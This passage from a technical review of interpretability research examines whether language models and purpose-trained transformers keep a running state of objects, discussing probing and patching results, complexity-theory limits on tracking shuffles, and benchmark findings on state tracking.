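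### Three predicted failures

A tag that ignores boxes should cause mistakes that a board would not. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases:

- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, where there is no hat, and asks about Box 3. The tag should make the model leave out the hat.
- **Two of a kind.** Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. The tag should suppress the word "pill" and so make the other pill disappear too.
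- **Putting back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0, and asks about Box 0. If the model ignores the order of the two sentences, the tag may still suppress the peach.

The table shows how often the model lost the object in this way. The last two columns give the share of those failures in which erasing the tag brought the object back:

| Case | Lost, CodeLlama-13B | Lost, Llama 3.1 70B | Restored, CodeLlama-13B | Restored, Llama 3.1 70B |
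|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Two of a kind | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Putting back | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The omissions alone would not prove that the tag was responsible, because CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out for other reasons and the researchers give no rates for the same texts without the removal. The wrong-box case, unlike the pills case, also has another possible explanation, since a person told to take the hat out of Box 0 might assume the instruction was a mistake and take it out of Box 3.

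The repairs make the evidence much stronger. Erasing the tag at a single word restored most of the missing hats and pills in both models, though these figures come from whichever layer worked best and may slightly overstate the effect. Erasing the tag was less effective for the peach in CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to work out which sentence came later. The larger model's figure for the peach means very little because that model lost the peach in only about three of the 300 texts.

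### Why the larger model can put the peach back

Llama 3.1 70B almost never lost the peach, so a remove tag that always prevailed cannot fully explain its behavior. The model may update a state, but if it had an accurate record of every box, it should also have kept the hat and the pill, and it lost the hat in half of the texts.

The 70B model's results better fit a simpler rule, which is to go by the last sentence that mentions an object. The model succeeds with the peach, where the rule gives the right answer because the last mention puts it in Box 0. It struggles with the hat and the pill, which were last mentioned when they were removed, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

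The rule only partly fits the results. It predicts failure every time in the first two cases, but the model kept the hat about half the time and the pill almost three quarters of the time. The model must therefore often have taken into account which box the object was removed from. Tang and colleagues also saw signs of a box-specific removal signal, but considered it too weak to override the tag. The signal may be stronger in larger models.

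The addition might also produce a stronger signal than the removal, regardless of their order. Giving the model the same two sentences in both orders would help distinguish this from a preference for later mentions. If only signal strength matters, the model should name the peach even when the removal comes last.

### What the probes could have missed

The probes for colour in Othello-GPT failed because the model encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour. The global probes may have failed for a similar reason. Each one is trained to detect a particular object, such as the apple, but language models often represent things by their order in the text. An activation might encode that the third object is now in Box 1. The apple could be the third object in one text and the sixth in another, so a linear probe for "apple" would miss this information even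 if it covered every box. Probes trained to detect the first, second and third objects instead could test for this.

A probe on one vector would also miss a state spread over many tokens. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) studied how models recall facts learned in training. In early and middle layers, copying the activation at the entity's name changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the activation at the final token changed it in only about 2.4%. In late layers, the pattern reversed. Information can therefore be present at earlier tokens from the start but not reach the final token until late layers.

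Other results from the box task suggest that the scattered information does not form a current state either. Tang and colleagues probed the activations at one operation for what earlier operations had added or removed, and the probes did little better than chance. The activations at each sentence seem to record only that sentence's change, leaving the model with the original description and a list of separate changes. A box's current contents can be worked out from these, just as they can from the text itself.

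A more serious concern is that the models were doing the task badly. The main experiments used prompts without instructions or worked examples. The table gives the percentage of complete answers that were correct, by the number of operations that had affected the queried box:

| Operations | CodeLlama-13B, no examples | Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | Llama 3.1 70B, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
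| 2 | 23.1 | 56.3 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 65.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 29.8 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 26.4 | 57.3 |

CodeLlama never said that a box was empty, which caused many of its errors, but its accuracy was below 30% even on the non-empty boxes. Failing to find a board-like representation in a model that is usually wrong is weak evidence about how a model gets the answer right. The comparison of layers avoids this problem by using only correct answers. The obvious next step for the global probes is to test the 70B model with two worked examples, a setting in which it can do the task.

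Examples in the prompt may change how a model solves a task as well as how accurately it does so. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests three Qwen3 models with and without examples. The models had to infer the layout of a network of points from a random walk through it, then predict the point two steps to the right of a given point. The researchers removed the encoded layout from the activations and measured how much this hurt prediction in each condition. They conclude that examples lead the models to use the layout. The layout never changes during a text, so the result does not show how models update a state.

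Whether a pretrained model keeps a running state may also depend on the task. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies a running estimate of the hidden state of the process generating a sequence, and changes this estimate in the activations to test whether the model's predictions follow. Each next token depends on such an estimate, much as each legal move depends on the board. In the boxes task, the model can predict most of the text without knowing where anything is, and needs the contents of only one box at the end. Failing to find a board-like state in that task therefore doesn't rule out that pretrained models keep one when every prediction requires it.

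### Swaps that do not name the objects

Models may skip the updating because the operations name their objects, in which case an operation that doesn't name them would be a harder test. Oh and Demberg (2026) used such an operation in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", and then a question about Box R. They tested two Gemma and two Llama models, the newest of which was Gemma 3 12B, from 2025.

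A model with a board would record straight after the swap that Box R holds the sock. Oh and Demberg propose that the model instead leaves the original bindings alone and changes where it looks. The boxes and their objects have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. After a swap of boxes *i* and *j*, a question about the box with ID *k* leads to the object with ID *ρ*(*k*), where

*ρ*(*i*) = *j*, *ρ*(*j*) = *i*, and *ρ*(*k*) = *k* for every other box

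A question about Box R therefore starts from ID 0, switches to ID 1, and finds the sock where the text first mentioned it.

Patching supported this account. In the later layers, information about the sock's identity moved from its first mention to the answer without passing through the swap sentence, while information about the boxes did pass through it. The researchers also copied in activations from a text with a different swap. Doing this at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box, whereas doing it just before the answer affected the answers about all three. A strong effect just before the answer would be expected under either account, because the model has nearly finished by then. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative, because if the model had stored a complete new state there, copying it should have changed every answer that state covered.

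In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to pick the right one of three objects 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of heads. Changing the binding ID used for lookup in some of these heads redirected their attention to another object. Also changing the IDs stored at the original words largely cancelled this effect. The Llama models differed in depending more on the stored IDs than on the lookup ID.

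Naming the objects is therefore not the only reason that models avoid a full update. But Oh and Demberg mostly used a single swap, and a model can answer a question about one swap with one change of direction. With several relevant swaps, the model would have to follow them one after another, or combine them, after the question arrives. That may be why Llama 3 70B did no better with three swaps than it would have by ignoring them.

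### When an old value wins

Because the original entries stay in place, the model can retrieve them by mistake. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models texts that repeatedly assign a new value to the same thing, such as a person's preferred way of learning. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on equally long texts without reassignments. On texts with reassignments, it gave an earlier value in 331 of its 333 errors.

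A wrong answer about something that has changed is weak evidence that the model failed to record the change. On these errors, a probe on the last layer at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in a Llama model. When the researchers trained the probe on shuffled labels, that probability was at most 6.4%.

Guo and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention. In a simplified model with one layer, the chance of copying the current value, relative to that of copying any of the *k* old ones, is

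e^(*s*_c/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

where *s*_c is the attention score of the current value, *s*ⱼ are the scores of the old values, and *T* controls how sharply attention favours the highest score. If eight old values score as highly as the current one, the model will copy an old value eight times out of nine. No information has disappeared, but every update adds another competitor.

In five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, shifting attention from the old values to the current one corrected between 84% and 95% of the answers that had given an old value. This required identifying the current value beforehand, and a cruder version corrected only 13 of 491 such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. Guo and colleagues found that the old values models gave tended to be recent ones, whereas *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models and found a bias towards the earliest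 values.

One experiment by Guo and colleagues comes close to checking whether an altered state persists. In the small Pythia-160M, they replaced part of the activations at an update with the corresponding part from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation came in between. If the model carried a state forward from one sentence to the next, the correction should have lasted. However, the later turns mentioned the old value again, which may have drawn attention back to it.

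### Two thousand operations

Most of the models with published probing and patching results are small by 2026 standards or several years old. Newer systems can write out long chains of reasoning, and Guo and colleagues tested two of them on a problem that resembles a board game more than the boxes task does. Sixteen slots each hold a parcel or a file. A log then lists 2,048 operations, most of which rotate the current contents of two to four slots without naming those contents. The model has to ignore the operations that are cancelled or apply only to a test system.

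GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right contents for the queried slot in 9 of 40 logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40. Nine of Claude's replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt listed the final contents. On four trial logs, the researchers inserted a correct list of the contents before the last 512 operations, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time.

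All 31 of Claude's completed answers described starting from the queried slot and tracing its contents backwards through the log. In six of the nine unfinished replies, Claude had begun to simulate all sixteen slots from the beginning. Tracing backwards takes less work for a single question, but it provides no way to correct a mistake made along the way. In one log that Claude got wrong, it followed the right path through 210 changes, then picked the wrong slot from a cycle of four and ended up with the wrong file.

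In their written reasoning, these two systems trace one slot back from the question, much as the smaller models do in their activations. Guo and colleagues could look inside only openly available models, so they could not check what the activations of these two systems contain.

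## What theory and purpose-trained models show

Llama 3 70B usually gave the right answer about a light after five presses of its switches, but lost track of an apple after three swaps. The two problems differ in a mathematically precise way that affects how many layers a transformer needs.

### Shuffling three cups

Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row. Instruction *x* swaps the left and middle cups, and instruction *y* swaps the middle and right cups.

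| Instructions | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, then *y* | BAC | BCA |
| *y*, then *x* | ACB | CAB |

Flips of a single light switch have the same result in any order, so a model only has to count them. Counting is not enough for the cups, because the same two instructions produce different rows when their order is reversed.

But how the instructions are grouped makes no difference. Applying *x*, *y* and *x* one at a time gives BAC, then BCA, then CBA. A reader could instead merge the first two instructions into "move the left cup to the right end" and then apply *x*, or apply *x* first and merge the last two into "move the right cup to the left end". Both also give CBA. This lets a model merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, as Liu and colleagues proposed, though longer sequences still need more layers.

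In theory, a network could track three cups with a fixed number of layers, using a method described by Li, Guo and Andreas. Every shuffle of three cups is either a rotation, which moves all the cups round by the same number of places, or a rotation combined with one particular swap. Swapping and then rotating one way has the same effect as rotating the other way and then swapping. A network can therefore count the swaps before each rotation, reverse the rotation if the count is odd, and add up the results. Attention can do this kind of counting over the whole sequence at once.

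### The limit at five objects

No such shortcut is known for five or more objects, and there is good reason to think none exists. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains the argument, which uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰ however long the input is. The problems in NC¹ may need circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking arbitrary shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would also solve every other problem in NC¹.

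Transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, so none can track every possible shuffle of five objects at every length. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The number of layers stays the same as the text gets longer.
- The number of bits in each of the network's activations grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

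The limit still applies when a model is asked about only one object, because always correctly predicting where ball 5 ends up is an equally hard problem.

The wording of a task affects how hard it is. Merrill and colleagues point out that Kim and Schuster's standard boxes task is not among the hardest problems in NC¹. A story about five people trading coins is among the hardest if it says only that "Alice and Carl trade coins" and leaves the reader to work out which coins they hold.

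Chess is also in the hard class when each move is written as only a starting square and a destination. To prove this, Merrill and colleagues set up a black rook and four black queens in a row, and found a sequence of twelve moves that exchanges two of these pieces and leaves the rest where they were. Combining such sequences can produce any reordering of the five. The limit on language models therefore applies to chess models too. A chess model with a fixed number of layers can't track the board perfectly through every sequence of moves if the sequences can be arbitrarily long and nobody claims a draw by repetition.

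The theorem does not explain why Llama 3 70B failed after three swaps among three people. Three objects are below the threshold, and merging three swaps in pairs takes only two rounds. The model might have had enough layers but not learned to use them this way.

Merrill and colleagues also measured how many layers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on three problems, each with 60 possible states. The first was addition in which the total returns to zero at 60. The second was a problem in which order matters but which fixed-depth circuits can solve. The third used shuffles of five objects, where order also matters. Transformers needed more layers for longer sequences on the second and third problems, while a recurrent network needed only one layer for all three. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether transformers are unable to represent the fixed-depth solution to the second problem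 or just have trouble learning it.

### Two algorithms for following shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas studied how trained transformers track shuffles. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles each, for three objects and for five, and trained models to give the arrangement after every shuffle. Most experiments started from the pretrained Pythia-160M. Others used Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, some pretrained and some randomly initialized.

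The models consistently learned one of two methods. In the first, called the associative algorithm, the network combines shuffles in a tree. After one layer, the activation at the fourth shuffle represents the combined effect of shuffles 3 and 4. After two layers, it represents all four, because the second layer adds the combined effect of shuffles 1 and 2, already computed at the second shuffle. In general, the activation after layer *l* covers the last 2ˡ shuffles, so seven layers are enough for a sequence of 100.

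The other method adds a shortcut based on parity, which is whether producing an arrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. The network computes parity in its early layers by checking whether the number of odd shuffles, those that take an odd number of swaps, is itself odd or even. This rules out half of the arrangements, leaving three out of six for three objects and 60 out of 120 for five. The network then uses a tree to determine which of the remaining arrangements is correct.

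To distinguish the methods, the researchers used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle. At a chosen layer, they copied the activations for the opening stretch of one sequence into the run on the other and checked whether the answer changed to match. In early layers, copying a short stretch was enough, because information about the first shuffle had not yet spread far along the sequence. The length needed grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines shuffles in a tree. In the parity models, copying activations for part of the sequence in the middle layers often produced an answer that was right except for its parity.

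Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Probes could read parity from the early layers of the parity models, but only from the last layer of the tree models, if at all. In one parity model for three objects, an attention head favoured odd shuffles at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the corresponding tree model did so at more than 3.3%. Both types of model eventually failed on sequences longer than those in training, though the tree models usually handled longer sequences than the parity models did. When the parity models began to get the arrangement wrong, they still got the parity right.

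Networks using the two algorithms would show these patterns, but the patterns don't prove that the networks carry out the algorithms exactly. They do count against two alternatives: applying the shuffles one at a time, and using the fixed-depth method available for three objects. The researchers found no evidence that any model did either.

### What decides which method a model learns

Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the tree, while those starting from random weights tended to learn the parity shortcut. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether pretrained or not. Model size made little difference. Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned.

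Earlier training could also determine which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the parity shortcut, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree. Models starting from random weights always learned the tree if they had first been trained to predict the next token in artificial documents where some tokens tended to occur together. Training on completely random documents had no effect, so the documents' statistical structure must have mattered.

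Both algorithms produce a complete arrangement at every token, so these models resemble Othello-GPT more than the language models in the boxes experiments do. But the arrangement at one token does not generally come from the one at the previous token, because the tree combines the effects of two long stretches of events.

These models started from pretrained weights, but they were then trained for 20 passes over data in which each shuffle was written as a special symbol and followed by the correct state. The finding is therefore not about ordinary language models. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in natural language. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating across the text or across the layers.

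### Learning to follow variables in a program

The shuffling experiments studied a fixed set of objects. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a network learns to connect names with values. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers from random weights on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable:

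> b = 8
> q = b
> z = q
> #z:

The answer in this shortened example is 8, three steps from *z*. The real programs have chains of one to four steps, mixed with assignments that don't affect the answer.

For the first 800 training steps, the model learned little more than that the answer is a number, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then rose to 56% as the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This guess is often right because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. At about step 14,000, the model began to learn a more general method, with which it eventually reached over 99.9% accuracy on new programs.

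Wu and colleagues traced the network's method by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying activations between the two versions of the program. In the example, the value moves from "8" to the "b" on the second line, then to the "q" on the third, then to the question. This happens mainly between the sixth and tenth layers, and later heads move the value to the final colon. One attention head carries values across two different links in the chain, which suggests the network reuses part of its procedure. The explanation is less complete for the longest chains, where the signal was harder to trace.

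Variable names and numbers occupy separate parts of the activations. Swapping the part that encodes the number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the part that encodes the name did so in 87%. This separation resembles the one Feng and Steinhardt found between identities and binding IDs, although the names here are a fixed set of 26 letters.

The fully trained model still uses the early guess. When the answer is on the first line, it often sends the answer straight to the end without following the chain. The general method overrides this shortcut when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. A model can therefore be nearly perfectly accurate while using a mixture of rules, as in Othello-GPT.

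Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only what it needs to answer the question, not the program's complete state, but this needs some qualification. The assignments come before the question, so the model processes them without information about which chain will matter. To have the value ready at the third line of the example, it must resolve some references in advance, probably including some in chains that turn out to be irrelevant. The evidence fits values stored at many separate lines better than a complete table of variables at one token.

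### Four kinds of change

The studies so far use tasks of very different difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts such tasks on one scale by comparing them with assignments in a program:

| Type of change | In code | In a text | What a reader needs to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | let x = 4 | The apple is in Box 1 | Find the value |
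| Overwriting by value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Alice enters the canteen | Find the latest value |
| Change based on the old value | x = x + 5 | Someone flips the switch | Combine the changes |
| Change by reference | swap x and y | Ann and Ben swap what they hold | Follow values from one holder to another |

Each level includes the ones above it. The binding-ID experiments belong in the first row because their texts describe no changes. The standard boxes task is closest to the second, since the last mention of an object shows where it is. The swaps in Oh and Demberg's experiments work like the assignments in the last row. Mathematically, though, swaps among three or four objects belong to the third level, and only swaps among five or more require the fourth.

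The level of problem a transformer can solve in texts of any length depends partly on how precisely it calculates. In one standard model with fixed precision, it can solve the problems in the first row and no others. Allowing more precision only in the attention calculation adds some, but not all, of the problems in the second row. An idealised transformer can solve everything up to the third row if its precision grows with the length of the text and its attention selects only the best matches. These results imply that even overwriting is not trivial for a transformer.

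The paper's benchmark, StateBench, contains problems from all four levels with 8 to 64,000 assignments. To make the levels comparable, the researchers started each set from the same problem and changed only the type of assignment, keeping the number of variables, the number of distinct values and the positions of the changes the same.

In the first experiments, networks with 275 million parameters were trained directly on the task, using up to 256 assignments. Transformers learned to handle fixed and overwritten values at these lengths, but did not fully learn the general problems. Networks using Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned all four levels at the training lengths and remained accurate on the first three even with sequences 250 times as long.

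### How pretrained and frontier models perform

The researchers also tested Olmo 3 7B, a pretrained transformer from 2025, and a 2026 version that combines attention with recurrent layers. The models had to choose the final state from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Both did well on fixed values. On overwritten values they reached only about 90%, and their accuracy fell as the texts grew longer. On general changes they did no better than guessing, even on the shortest problems. Recurrent layers are suited to tracking, but ordinary pretraining apparently did not teach the 2026 model to use them for this task.

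Four recent commercial systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state themselves. All did well on fixed and overwritten values. On the two harder levels, their performance declined as the input grew, falling to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These failures occurred on very long problems, so they do not show that the systems would struggle with a few swaps.

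The wording had a large effect on the pretrained models. The benchmark presents the same problems in six forms, including code, spreadsheet instructions, coloured lights and people moving between rooms. The easiest form hides sentences about "special magic numbers" in unrelated prose. Small models were almost perfect on fixed values in that form, but close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled longer sequences in that form. The overall results use each model's best score on any of the six forms, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to be the only reason for the failure on general changes.

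A test in a single format, such as numbered boxes, can therefore underestimate what a model can track. Artificial tasks can also be too easy. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) warns that a larger model may succeed at a small or very regular task by memorising much of its structure or finding a shortcut.

### Does the training task explain the difference?

Game models have a readable board, while language models apparently do not. A common explanation is that they learn to predict different things. In Othello, a mistake about almost any square can lead to a worse prediction, but few words in a story depend on where every object is. The transformer design cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of model share it.

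There is direct evidence that the form of the training signal matters. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained a six-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 4, starting again from zero whenever the total reached 5. They varied only what the network had to produce, and searched for the smallest training set that gave almost perfect results. For sequences of up to 20 numbers, they found:

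| What the transformer had to produce | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|
| Only the final total | not learned |
| The current total at each number, while reading | about 2 million |
| All the running totals, written out after the sequence | about 1,700 |

The same network learned the task when it was trained to give the state at every step, after failing to learn it from final answers alone. Li, Guo and Andreas's models also had to give the state after every shuffle, and they learned to represent it. Toshniwal and colleagues similarly made BART much more accurate about whole situations by training it to report the beakers' contents.

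A network's design still affects how it responds to a given training signal. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a recurrent network has to add each event to its state immediately because it cannot look back at the input, whereas a transformer can use the event later. On the task of telling whether a sum was odd or even, a recurrent network learned sequences of up to 30 numbers from only 54 examples with final answers. The transformer failed at a maximum length of 20.

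Applying this explanation to language models remains partly conjecture. Tang and colleagues did not train a model to test their idea that naming the objects discourages updating. The experiments with running totals and shuffles give the model the state itself as the correct answer, which ordinary text and lists of Othello moves do not. It is also unclear how often ordinary text requires a reader to track general changes. *Hierarchy* found that, in a collection of short Python programs, many outputs were sensitive to changes at almost every step and many others to changes at very few, but it has no comparable figures for prose.

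The amount and variety of the training data must matter as well as the training task. Both Othello models learned to predict moves, but the one trained on championship games represented the board much less accurately than the one trained on random games. A fixed board probably helps too.

One could test the explanation more directly by training two copies of a language model on the same texts about boxes, one to answer questions about a single box and the other to answer questions that depend on every box, such as how many are empty. If only the second copy developed a readable global state, the cause would be that its predictions depend on many entities at once.

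### Writing the state into the text

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing down intermediate states. For the three cups, it could write "BAC", then "BCA", then "CBA". Each written row becomes input, so even the first layer can use it at the next step. The network then needs only enough layers to find the next instruction and apply it to the latest row. Total computation grows with the length of the written answer, but the number of layers does not.

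The network needed about a thousandth as many examples to write the running totals after the sequence as to produce them while reading. It had to give every intermediate total in both cases, but it could use one total as input when computing the next only if it wrote them after the sequence. This explains the small figure in the last row of the table.

Written reasoning also relies on retrieval, which transformers do well. To write the seventh state, the model has to find the seventh event in the original text, a problem like those that binding IDs solve. Recurrent networks had more trouble with this format, probably because they had to recall the whole sequence from a single state after reading it.

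A network that writes out its steps may still not have learned a general rule for updating. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared how much data it took to train a separate transformer for each sequence length from 2 to 10 and to train one transformer for all those lengths. If the shared transformer had learned a reusable update rule, it should have needed less data than the separate ones combined. With written steps, it needed more than three times as much. The learned solutions also failed on sequences longer than those in training, even though each step required the same simple addition.

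A model's written output may also describe only part of the situation. When Claude Opus 4.8 traced one slot back through the log, a reader could not have learned the contents of the other fifteen slots from its text.
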